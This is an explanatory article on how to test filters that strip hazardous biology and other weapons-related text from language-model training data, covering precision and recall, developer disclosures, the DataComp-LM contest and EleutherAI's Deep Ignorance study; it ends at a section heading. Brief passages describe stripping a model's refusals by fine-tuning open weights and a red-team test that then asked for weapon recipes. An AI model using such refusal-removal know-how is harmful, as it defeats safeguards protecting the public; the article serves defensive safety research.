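# Testing hazardous-content filters with open data-filtering benchmarks

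## Why hazard filters lack a common test

A hazard filter is a program that strips a language model's training data of text that could teach the model something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Several large developers now use one, and the case for it is strongest when a company plans to let anyone download the finished model. It is hard to find out which filters work and how much other knowledge the model loses because of them. Researchers had a similar problem with filters that pick out text likely to make a model more capable. They dealt with it by setting up open benchmarks, in which every entrant trains the same model in the same way and changes only the data. Nobody seems to have done this for hazard filters yet.

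### What a filter does to a model

A language model begins as a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, with more or less random values. Pretraining adjusts these values to make the model useful. The training software splits a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus, into tokens (words or fragments of words). It gives the model a run of tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process with more text. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, its first downloadable model, on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

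This training procedure does not distinguish between kinds of knowledge. It lowers the loss on a cookery blog in the same way as on the methods section of a virology paper. Filtering therefore happens before training. A filter goes through the corpus, usually document by document, and a document it removes never affects the model's parameters.

Most users encounter a different safeguard, refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline certain requests that it has the knowledge to answer. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that has come closest so far to running a hazard-filter trial, points out that the model still has this knowledge, and that anyone with its weights can remove the refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning).

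Most data filters are not designed to remove dangerous content. A quality filter, for example, keeps the documents that a developer expects to make the model more capable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses a typical quality filter in its experiments, which drops documents whose lines, paragraphs or short word sequences repeat too often. The researchers made four different training sets by changing only the filter's thresholds. Anthropic describes a hazard filter on its Alignment Science Blog. A classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, identified potentially harmful information related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the researchers removed it from the pretraining data.

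Quality filters and hazard filters can conflict. For example, a quality filter should keep a clear, well-organised paper on growing a dangerous virus, which a hazard filter should remove.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 50 of them hazardous. A filter flags 80 documents, of which 40 are hazardous. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 40/80, or 50%. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it flags, is 40/50, or 80%. Removing the flagged documents leaves 920, of which 10 are hazardous. It also removes 40 harmless documents, which will tend to be the ones that most resemble the hazardous material, so the filter is more likely to remove textbook immunology than football reports.

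Many filters give each document a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which documents are removed. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but usually removes more harmless ones too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites 44% precision at 98% recall for the hazardous-biology classifier from EleutherAI's trial. At that setting, the classifier removed over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

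A filter's precision depends partly on how much of the corpus is hazardous, so precision figures from different corpora are hard to compare. If the made-up filter is run on 1,000 documents of which only 5 are hazardous, and it still catches 80% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags about 4% of the harmless ones, it flags 4 hazardous documents and about 42 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 50% to about 9%.

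A more basic limitation is that both numbers describe documents, while the purpose of a filter is to limit what a model learns. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model (64 million parameters) on simple synthetic stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forbidden knowledge and letting varying amounts of it past the filter. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a little got through. On that evidence, a filter with 95% recall may not remove 95% of the knowledge, and the only way to learn how a filter has affected a model is to train the model and test it.

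### What developers disclose

EleutherAI wrote in August 2025 that some developers report filtering data for safety, but none describes the method, the amount of data removed or the measured effect on what the model can do. This still largely holds. One example at the time was gpt-oss, which OpenAI released that summer as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. According to the model card, the developer's description of a new model, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" by reusing its existing filtering for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this passage, along with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who said of big companies' filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

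Her explanation was that the companies have the money for such experiments but keep quiet about pretraining, partly to protect a competitive lead and partly for fear of copyright suits. Academic and non-profit groups would publish, but most cannot afford to train models from scratch.

The 2026 documents mostly fit the remark. One example is Beam, from November. Reflection AI lists pretraining data filtering among its safety measures but gives it a single paragraph. That paragraph covers duplicates, pornographic and similar content, and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training, so it does not describe a hazard filter in the sense used here. Reflection AI does not say what share of the data it removed or what effect this had, although it does publish details of its other safety work. A page later, on teaching the model to refuse, it reports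 that safety examples make up 1.6% of one fine-tuning dataset and that a later stage of training uses five harmful requests for every harmless one.

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026 with a short model card and even shorter documentation of its training data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation. The company says more about its testing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how four outside organisations probed the model before release, and how the company fine-tuned it adversarially to see what an attacker might get out of it. These tests are worthwhile, but they show only what the finished model can do, not whether anything in the training data gave it those capabilities.

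Meta's account of the safeguards on Muse Spark, a closed model, covers filtering in one clause, "filtering the data the model learns from," at the start of a list of protections. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open, the downloadable model that followed in October 2026, received extra safety training and met Meta's own release criteria.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, is the exception. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company removed cyber-related data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model, and then measured the difference. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

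It is unclear how much this result shows about the filter. The test is Moonshot's own, and nobody outside the company has verified the result. Neither The Indian Express nor The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports how the company found the material or what share of the data it removed. The News International adds that Moonshot removed the material from both the text for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining run, and the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards. The 9.5-point gap is the combined effect of both removals, and the reports don't give enough information to separate them. Moonshot has only partly filled in one of EleutherAI's three blanks.

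### Results that cannot rank filters

Fuller disclosure would help, but it would not be enough. Academic groups describe their methods in detail, and their results still do not agree.

Resistance to relearning, which matters a great deal for open-weight models, is the amount of fine-tuning on the forbidden subject needed to restore the knowledge that filtering kept out. EleutherAI's filtered models were still behind their unfiltered counterpart after 300 million tokens of biology papers. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of Wikipedia, and their model caught up after 85 million tokens. The difference could come from the filters, but it could also come from model size, training data or the way each study measured recovery. EleutherAI's models had 6.9 billion parameters, learned mainly from web text and were scored on a multiple-choice exam. The Wikipedia model had 254 million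 parameters and was evaluated by its loss on biology text.

Newer work uses another measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer can improve on filtering by adding occasional pretraining steps that raise the model's loss on text about the unwanted subject. They measured how many tokens of medical text from PubMed a model needed to reach an unfiltered model's loss. At one billion parameters, the model with the added steps needed over 20 times as many tokens as the model with filtering alone. This result doesn't show whose filter is best, because Glarou and Jaggi held the filter constant.

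Giving every model the same exam would not by itself provide a common test for hazard filters. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models the same 200 questions on molecular biology. Kimi K3 got 59.3% of them right and Beam 48.5%, and the lowest score was 43.2%. Because the models differ in size, corpus, training method and much else, these scores can't establish whether cleaner data explains Beam's lower result. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, has a similar limitation. The developers removed the models' refusals and asked for weapon recipes. None of the recipes they examined contained enough information for someone to build the weapon at home, which they attributed to "concept collapse" in the altered models. Without an otherwise identical model trained on different data, it is unclear what effect, if any, a filter had on this result.

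According to Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro lost 9.5 points to the risk-reduction measures but still beat its predecessor on the cyber test. Someone comparing only the two models would have concluded that removing the cyber data had no effect, or even that it raised the score.

### Changing only the filter

The remedy is a controlled experiment. Choose one pool of text, D, and one training recipe, A, which fixes the model's architecture, its settings, the number of tokens and the code. Choose a test of hazardous knowledge, H, and a test of general ability, G. Train a baseline model on the pool as it stands, then train another on what a filter f leaves of it, and compute two differences:

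- hazardous knowledge removed = H(A(D)) − H(A(f(D)))
- general ability lost = G(A(D)) − G(A(f(D)))

A good filter makes the first number large and keeps the second close to zero. When A, D, H and G are held fixed, any difference between two filters' numbers comes from what the filters removed, apart from random variation between training runs. But in the published studies, all four change along with f.

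Individual research groups already run controlled comparisons in-house. EleutherAI kept every setting except the data identical across its models, and cites this as its reason for attributing the differences it found to filtering. Shilov and colleagues compared a weak filter, which dropped only Wikipedia's biology articles, with a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The strictly filtered model took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, against 85 million for the weakly filtered one. The gap is small, but the two numbers are comparable. Groups still lack a shared setup for testing one another's filters on equal terms.

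Open weights are not enough to check a filter's reported effect. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the comparison, swap in another filter and see whether the reported difference appears. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by November 4, 2026, which would let outsiders test the filtered model. But the 90.5% figure is for an internal version, which they could not rebuild without the data that Moonshot removed. With a public corpus, critics could also read the discarded documents and count the harmless ones themselves, instead of relying on the developer's figure for precision.

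As of December 2026, no hazard-filter track or leaderboard appears to exist. The evidence for this is modest, since a search of research preprints posted since August 2025 found none but could have missed a contest announced only on a website. The literature also suggests that there is none. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that the field had no standard benchmark even for tamper resistance, which is how hard it is to put the missing knowledge back into a model, and Glarou and Jaggi were still reporting results on their own measure in November 2026. DataComp-LM, an existing contest, does hold the model and the recipe fixed, but it rewards filters for making models more capable.

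## How DataComp-LM compares training sets

DataComp-LM is an open contest to build the best training set for a language model. Entrants choose the training documents, and the organisers fix everything else, including the tests for the trained models. Researchers from 23 institutions, among them the University of Washington, Apple and the Toyota Research Institute, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

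### The pool and the five scales

Every entrant to the main contest starts from the same pool of text. The text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web. The organisers took everything it had collected before 2023, extracted the readable text from each page and did no further cleaning. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the contest, puts the pool at 240 trillion tokens, about ten times what Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam. The code page, mlfoundations' *DataComp-LM (DCLM)*, gives over 300 trillion. The pool still contains spam and duplicates, along with any material on growing viruses that Common Crawl collected.

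Few participants could process the whole pool, so DataComp-LM divides the competition into five scales, each with its own model size, token budget and random sample of the pool.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion |
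| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion |

At a "1x" scale, the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that produces the best model for a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model, with 412 million parameters, therefore trains on about 8.2 billion tokens. The "2x" scale doubles the ratio. One run takes from 26 to 7,300 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

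The pool is about 57 times as large as the token budget at every scale, so an entrant can discard about 98% of it before running short of fresh text. Entrants can discard more than that, because the training code has an option to repeat documents. The code page lists the smallest pool as 137 billion tokens, which would be only 17 times the budget. The paper gives 469 billion, which is probably right because it matches the ratio at the other scales.

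### What entrants may change

DataComp-LM has two tracks. In the filtering track, entrants select training data from the pool for their scale. In the mixing track, they can add other sources, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, and choose the proportions.

mlfoundations divides the work into five steps: selecting the raw sources, processing the text, tokenising and shuffling it, training the model and evaluating it. Entrants may write their own code for the processing, but the leaderboard accepts only entries that used the official scripts from tokenising onwards. Choosing a scale in the training script also sets the hyperparameters, such as how far each update moves the model's parameters. The scripts leave a trail of small record files too. The record for a model points to the dataset that produced it, which makes it easier for someone else to trace a score back to the data.

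Appendix C of *DataComp-LM* contains the rules. Five apply to both tracks:

- Entrants must document the main components of their entry.
- They should make the dataset, or working code that reproduces it, freely available. The organisers may still accept an entry without this, but they mark it on the leaderboard.
- They must tokenise and shuffle the data with the official script.
- They cannot change the training or evaluation code.
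- They may use test questions only for evaluation and for finding and removing copies of those questions in the training data.

Section C.2, on the filtering track, adds that the dataset must come entirely from the pool for the chosen scale. The organisers require this partly for fairness, since a bigger or cleaner starting pool would give an entrant an advantage unrelated to the filter. They also want methods that would still work for very large models. Someone who used the 15.7-trillion-token pool to train the smallest model would need only 8.2 billion tokens, or 0.05% of it. A filter that selective might win at the small scale, but it could never supply the trillions of tokens that a large model needs.

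Section C.2 also lets entrants extract text from the original web archives in their own way, and use models trained on outside data to score or paraphrase documents in the pool. Allowing paraphrases leaves a loophole, because a language model asked to rewrite a web page could write out a textbook chapter it had memorised. The organisers say they will reject entries that add outside data this way.

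Allowing outside data matters for hazard filters because most of them depend on a classifier trained on examples of dangerous text. If the rules banned all outside data, entrants would have to find those examples in the pool.

In the mixing track, entrants may use any freely available source that contains no test data (section C.3). They must list their sources, the weight of each, and how the number of training tokens compares with the size of the source collection. This track is a poor template for comparing hazard filters. If one entrant filters web pages and another filters scientific papers, their models will learn different amounts of biology regardless of the filters.

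### How the scores work

The official evaluation has 53 tasks and produces three main scores. The MMLU score is plain accuracy on a four-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to virology, with five solved examples in the prompt. CORE is an average over 22 tasks that give a fairly steady signal even for small models. One such task is picking the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene. EXTENDED is an average over all 53 tasks.

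Raw accuracies do not average well, because guessing earns 50% on a two-choice task, 25% on a four-choice task and about nothing when the model has to write out the answer. CORE and EXTENDED therefore use centred accuracy. If a is the model's accuracy on a task and b is the chance level, both as fractions, then

centred accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Centred accuracy is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect model. The organisers' best model answered 63.7% of MMLU questions correctly, so its centred accuracy is (0.637 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.516. Another of their models answered 26.3% correctly, about two-fifths as many, but its centred accuracy is only 0.017 because it did barely better than guessing. CORE and EXTENDED are averages of centred accuracy, multiplied by 100.

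For more than a year, the formula used the wrong value of b for some tasks. If b were set to 0.25 for a two-choice task, when it should be 0.5, a model that guesses would score (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.33, instead of 0. In September 2025 mlfoundations corrected the chance levels of some multiple-choice tasks, and most scores fell by a point or two. The maintainers expect the order of entries to stay nearly the same, but warn against comparing old scores directly with new ones. A hazard benchmark would be more vulnerable to this kind of mistake, because its best entries should score close to chance on the forbidden subject, where a small error in b could make some remaining knowledge look like none.

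### What the filter trials found

The organisers ran 416 experiments before inviting entries. In the most useful set of these, they first cleaned the web text using the recipe of RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset that relied on deduplication and simple rules about features such as document length and repetition. They then applied different filters to the cleaned text and trained a separate model at the 1B-1x scale on the text each filter kept.

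| Filter added to the RefinedWeb baseline | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages that matter most in the web's network of links (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Remove documents with nearly the same meaning (SemDedup) | 27.1 |
| Classifier working on ready-made text embeddings (BGE) | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the document is useful for training (AskLLM) | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a simple language model finds predictable (perplexity) | 29.0 |
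| Keep text where a language model is confident about the likely words (top-k logits) | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

These scores predate the correction, so they would probably be slightly lower now. Three of the seven filters did worse than no filter, although each was based on a reasonable idea. The best filter, fastText, was also among those that needed the least compute. It gives every word and short word sequence a list of numbers, averages them over the document and turns the average into a probability that the document belongs to one of two classes. It doesn't model arguments or even sentences, but it beat a method that ran a full language model on each document.

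The classifier's success seems to have depended on its training examples. DataComp-LM used about 200,000 texts from two sources as the good class: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other class consisted of random web pages. When Wikipedia articles were used as the good examples for the same classifier at the 7B-1x scale, CORE fell from 41.0 to 35.7. This large drop suggests that people who build hazard classifiers should compare sets of examples as carefully as types of classifier.

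The organisers also chose to keep only the top 10% of documents by fastText score, which gave a CORE of 41.0 in the same trials, against 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The percentage applies to documents left after the earlier cleaning, so the final share of the raw pool is much smaller. They named the resulting dataset DCLM-Baseline.

DataComp-LM also collected human quality judgements on a few hundred documents, and checked whether the filters that agreed best with these judgements led to the best models. It found no clear relationship, which is one more reason to judge a filter by the model trained on the data it selects.

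The comparison of DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu, a Hugging Face dataset of web pages selected for educational value, shows the design most clearly. DataComp-LM trained a 7B model on each dataset for 0.28 trillion tokens, and only the data differed. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3% on MMLU and the DCLM-Baseline model scored 50.8%, a gap of 13.5 points that is far too large to be noise. On CORE, with the corrected chance levels, the scores were 39.6 and 47.3.

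The code page also lists well-known models trained without the shared recipe. Llama 3 8B scores 66.2% on MMLU after training on 15 trillion tokens, while the organisers' longest-trained model scores 63.7% after only 2.6 trillion. The second score is impressive for DCLM-Baseline, but as with Reflection AI's 13 models, too much else differs between the models to attribute the result to the filter.

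### Earlier contests and later ones

DataComp-LM takes its design from DataComp, a 2023 contest for datasets of captioned images. Entrants chose training data from pools of 12.8 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The organisers' code then trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions, and tested it on 38 tasks. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which has AI agents select the data, states that the "only degree of freedom is the subset of pairs retained for training."

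DataComp gave entrants web addresses rather than the images themselves, so its pool shrinks as images go offline. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports downloading only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool, because the other 10% were no longer on the web. Two groups that download the pool a year apart will therefore filter slightly different data. DataComp-LM avoids this problem by distributing the text itself. A hazard benchmark would have even more reason to do so, because the loss of a few specialist sites could remove much of the relevant biology.

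DataPerf and BabyLM are related contests. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) describes DataPerf as a set of leaderboards for selecting, debugging and cleaning several kinds of data. BabyLM, which began in 2023, is roughly the reverse of DataComp-LM. Entrants compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence. In the original main tracks, everyone used the same text and varied the model, so a good score reflected the training method rather than any filtering by the entrant.

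It is hard to tell how active the DataComp-LM leaderboard is. mlfoundations describes it as regularly updated, and the September 2025 correction shows that someone was maintaining the code then, but the correction is not evidence of new entries. Recent papers suggest that researchers now use the DataComp contests mainly as experimental tools. Both of the 2026 papers on image filtering used DataComp's smallest pool and its training set-up, and reported the results in the papers themselves.

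Newer contests of this kind use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. *DCVLR*, a competition at NeurIPS 2025, gave entrants a million image-text pairs and asked them to pick or build a set of 1,000 or 10,000 for fine-tuning a fixed model. Farina, De Min and colleagues (2026) released the closest thing to a direct successor, *DataComp-VLM*, in June 2026. It assembled 160 datasets for the same kind of controlled experiment, and at least three of the team had also worked on DataComp-LM. EuroHPC JU, the European funder, allocated the project 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer, according to its project page, *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*.

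*DataComp-VLM* found that the mixture of datasets matters more than filtering, which is nearly the opposite of what DataComp-LM found. This is probably because DataComp-LM starts with raw web text, which is mostly low quality, so a good filter helps a great deal, while DataComp-VLM starts with published datasets, most of which are already partly curated. DataComp-LM doesn't seem to have a successor for text-only pretraining, so it is still the natural starting point for a contest between hazard filters.

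### Safety in the existing contest

The image contest required entrants who brought their own data to list safety precautions, such as blurring faces and removing explicit images. The organisers could also run their own safety checks and disqualify entries that failed. These rules covered harm to the people in the pictures and to viewers, but not what a model might learn.

DataComp-LM has no safety score. The paper lists safety among the areas into which the benchmark could expand, and an appendix reports tests for social bias, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text. These are all faults in what a model writes in normal use, so a model could pass all these tests and still be able to explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

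If anything, DataComp-LM gives entrants a reason to keep hazardous text, because the winning classifier favours clear answers to questions on any subject. Nobody has published a count of the hazardous documents in DCLM-Baseline, but a filter that raises MMLU scores by concentrating informative text has probably concentrated some hazardous text too.

### What a hazard-filter contest could keep

Most of DataComp-LM would work unchanged for testing hazardous-content filters, because the shared pool, fixed recipe, official scripts and record files don't depend on what a filter is for. The token budget also helps, because other text replaces the documents a filter removes, so every model trains on the same amount. Otherwise, a model whose filter removed a lot would get less training and might know less biology for that reason alone.

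The raw pool is a bad starting point for testing hazard filters. A filter might remove a few per cent of it and leave all the spam, and a model trained on the rest would be too weak for anyone to see what the filter had done. mlfoundations already partly solves this by also providing versions of the pools that have gone through all the cleaning except the fastText step, so that entrants can test a replacement for that classifier. These entries have a separate leaderboard because the two sets of pools do not match exactly. For hazard filters, the organisers could give everyone DCLM-Baseline, which has already been filtered for quality. Each entrant would add one hazard filter, and the baseline would be a model trained on the unmodified dataset.

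The main obstacle to using DataComp-LM for a hazard trial is its scoring. A trial needs to measure how much hazardous knowledge a filter removes and how much general ability the model loses. DataComp-LM measures only general ability, and hazardous knowledge can raise a model's score just as other knowledge does. For example, virology is one of the 57 subjects in MMLU. If a filter lowered a model's virology score from 45% to the chance level of 25% and changed nothing else, the average over the subjects would fall by 20/57, or about 0.35 points, and the filter would rank below no filter on the present leaderboard.

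The same arithmetic makes the existing scores too coarse to measure a filter's side effects. A crude filter that deleted every page about cells, genes or disease would make a model useless to medical students, but the model's CORE score might barely change because many CORE tasks test everyday reasoning and simple language. Organisers could keep CORE as a check that a model still works in general, but they would have to add a test for the hazardous subject, another for closely related harmless science, and a rule for ranking entries on both.

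Two of the submission rules would also need to be reconsidered. The ban on changing the training code excludes Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, which adds its own steps to pretraining. Under the rule on publishing the dataset, anyone could compare the filtered data with the public pool and recover exactly the documents that the filter had flagged as dangerous.

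## The nearest existing trial: Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, resembles one round of a hazard-filter contest, except that the same team wrote all the filters. EleutherAI presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The team trained one model on DataComp-LM's quality-filtered web text and others on what remained after applying their own filters, then tested all the models on hazardous biology and general ability. The filtered models scored much lower on the forget domain, the subject a filter should keep out of a model, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. The study provides less evidence about which filter works best.

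### The training runs

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, twice as many as at DataComp-LM's largest scale. The first 500 billion tokens came from a deduplicated copy of the DataComp-LM text, about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, came from a more specialised mixture. Half of it was more web text, 23% was scientific papers, and most of the rest was instruction-following examples and Wikipedia articles.

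A filter trial needs a baseline model that knows something about the forget domain, because otherwise the filter has nothing to prevent. EleutherAI therefore chose an annealing mixture with extra science and trained only until the baseline answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice exam in hazardous biology. The final baseline scored 52.8%, while two popular open-weight models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.3% and 72.4% on the same exam. The study therefore measures the effect of filtering on a fairly weak model.

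The filtered models saw some documents a second time, which brought them up to the same token budget as the baseline.

### The keyword list and the classifier

To build a filter, the team needed labelled examples of the forget domain, which it took from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark made by other researchers. Its biology part contains 24,453 papers on subjects close to bioweapons, 66,360 papers on general biology, and the exam mentioned above. The exam and the first set of papers cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge that researchers test in place of the hazardous knowledge it is close to. For example, one exam question is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

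The first stage of the filter is a keyword list. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, processed 15,231 of the hazard-related papers and extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. In a second pass, it kept only the terms it classified as relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. The terms range from narrow ones such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, to ones such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells" that could appear in almost any biology writing.

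In the second stage, a classifier selects which flagged documents to remove. The team built it by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazard-related. Nearly all of WMDP's examples are scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture or a news story. The team therefore had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web documents.

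ModernBERT reads a long document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is hazardous. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so one chunk with a 2% probability of being hazardous was enough to remove a document. They chose this threshold because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents.

Creating and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went into rewriting papers for the classifier's training set, which a team has to do only once. But the filtering run used nearly a fifth as much chip time as training. According to EleutherAI, it took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while one training run takes about 15,600. The chips were probably idle for much of the filtering run, since ordinary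 processors do the keyword matching.

### The strong and weak versions

The main results compare a "strong" filter with a "weak" one. Both treat the 500 billion tokens of web text identically, skipping ModernBERT and removing every document that the keyword list flags. This removes 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million.

The two versions differ only in the annealing phase. The strong filter again relies on the keyword list alone and removes 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter passes flagged documents to ModernBERT and removes 4.96%. The removed documents are then replaced with others that the keyword list flagged but ModernBERT cleared, to keep the share of science about the same. Replacing them makes sense for training a good model, but it complicates the comparison, because the weak filter's results reflect both the removed text and its replacements. DataComp-LM's rules would let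 an entrant do the same as long as the replacements came from the pool.

### What the precision and recall figures measure

Shilov and colleagues attribute 44% precision and 98% recall to EleutherAI's classifier. Both numbers are in Appendix D of the preprint, but they describe the keyword list, and the appendix gives no equivalent figures for ModernBERT. EleutherAI tested the list on two sets of labelled documents:

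| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewritten versions | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The 44% figure mostly reflects how many harmless web documents the team added, so the second row is not the better guide to performance on web text. The team drew the extra documents from those the keyword list had already flagged, so every harmless one was bound to count as a false alarm. The percentages imply about 6,860 false alarms on the first set and 13,500 on the second. The difference of about 6,640 nearly matches the 6,637 harmless documents in the Llama-labelled part of the test set.

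The counts of labelled documents give a better estimate. Of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents given to Llama, it labelled about 8,500 (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. Llama was instructed to count borderline cases as hazardous, so the true share may be lower still. If 11% is right, about 31 million of the 35 million web documents that the filters removed were harmless, and the hazardous remainder was just under 1% of the corpus. This fits another result in Deep Ignorance, where the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents at a threshold of 0.5.

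Recall on web text is harder to estimate, because nobody labelled a sample of the 375 million documents that the keyword list let through. Recall would be about 91% if one in a thousand of them contained proxy knowledge, and about 51% if one in a hundred did. EleutherAI acknowledges that it did not measure the filters on the real corpus, but argues that recall must have been high enough because the filtered models scored so poorly on the hazard tests. That is reasonable, but it means the main evidence is the models' scores. The 98% figure shows little more than that the keyword list worked on the kind of paper the list was drawn from.

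The team also looked through a sample of the removed documents. Many were biomedical papers, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease. Many of the obvious mistakes involved the pandemic, such as a web page about oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020. Most of the removed Stack Exchange posts also looked harmless.

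### Effects on knowledge and general ability

EleutherAI measured proxy knowledge with two tests. The first was a four-choice exam of 868 WMDP questions, which remained after the team dropped 405 that other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together. The testing software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts it for length, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Chance is 25% on both tests.

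Deep Ignorance measured general ability with MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading (PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag). It tested every combination of the two filtering methods across the two phases of training.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Hazard exam | Hazard cloze | MMLU | Mean of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
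| Keywords (strong) | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords (weak) | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

All four filters clearly reduced proxy knowledge. The filtered models did little or no better than guessing on the cloze test, but still did noticeably better on the exam. The baseline's centred accuracy on the exam was 0.24 and the weak-filtered model's was 0.12, so the weak-filtered model kept half of the baseline's advantage over guessing.

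The ranking of the filters is much less certain. The weak filter has the lowest score on the exam, and the strong filter has the lowest on the cloze test. Averaged over both tests, the four filters are within about one point of each other. With 868 questions and an accuracy near 35%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.6 points, so this ordering could easily be due to chance. The gap of 6 to 9 points between the filtered models and the baseline on the exam is much less likely to be due to chance.

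A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam-style documents and is therefore worse at multiple-choice questions in general. To test this, the team gave the baseline and the weak-filtered model extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the hazard exam, and the gap stayed at almost ten points, so a real difference in knowledge is the more likely explanation.

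The filters barely reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak-filtered model beat the baseline by 1.8 points on the four-test average, mainly because of LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. This gain is somewhat doubtful, because the baseline scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in the main results but 51.9% in the extra-training experiment, before that training began. On the second set of scores, the weak filter's lead on the four-test average shrinks to 0.5 points.

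These results surprised the team, because the keyword list had removed a large amount of harmless text and the models still did well. In its article on the study, EleutherAI concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be right for general ability, but it doesn't follow for harmless biology. The claim that filtering caused no apparent overall loss covers only subjects outside biology, and the team reports its high-school and college biology scores in a chart without numbers. Biology students and medical researchers are most likely to notice what a filter like this removes.

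The results also don't show whether a far more selective filter works as well. EleutherAI trained and released a model using the 0.5 threshold in both phases, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, but the results table does not include it. If it scored about the same as the other filtered models on the hazard tests, there would be little reason to discard 8% of a corpus.

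### Retraining on the forget domain

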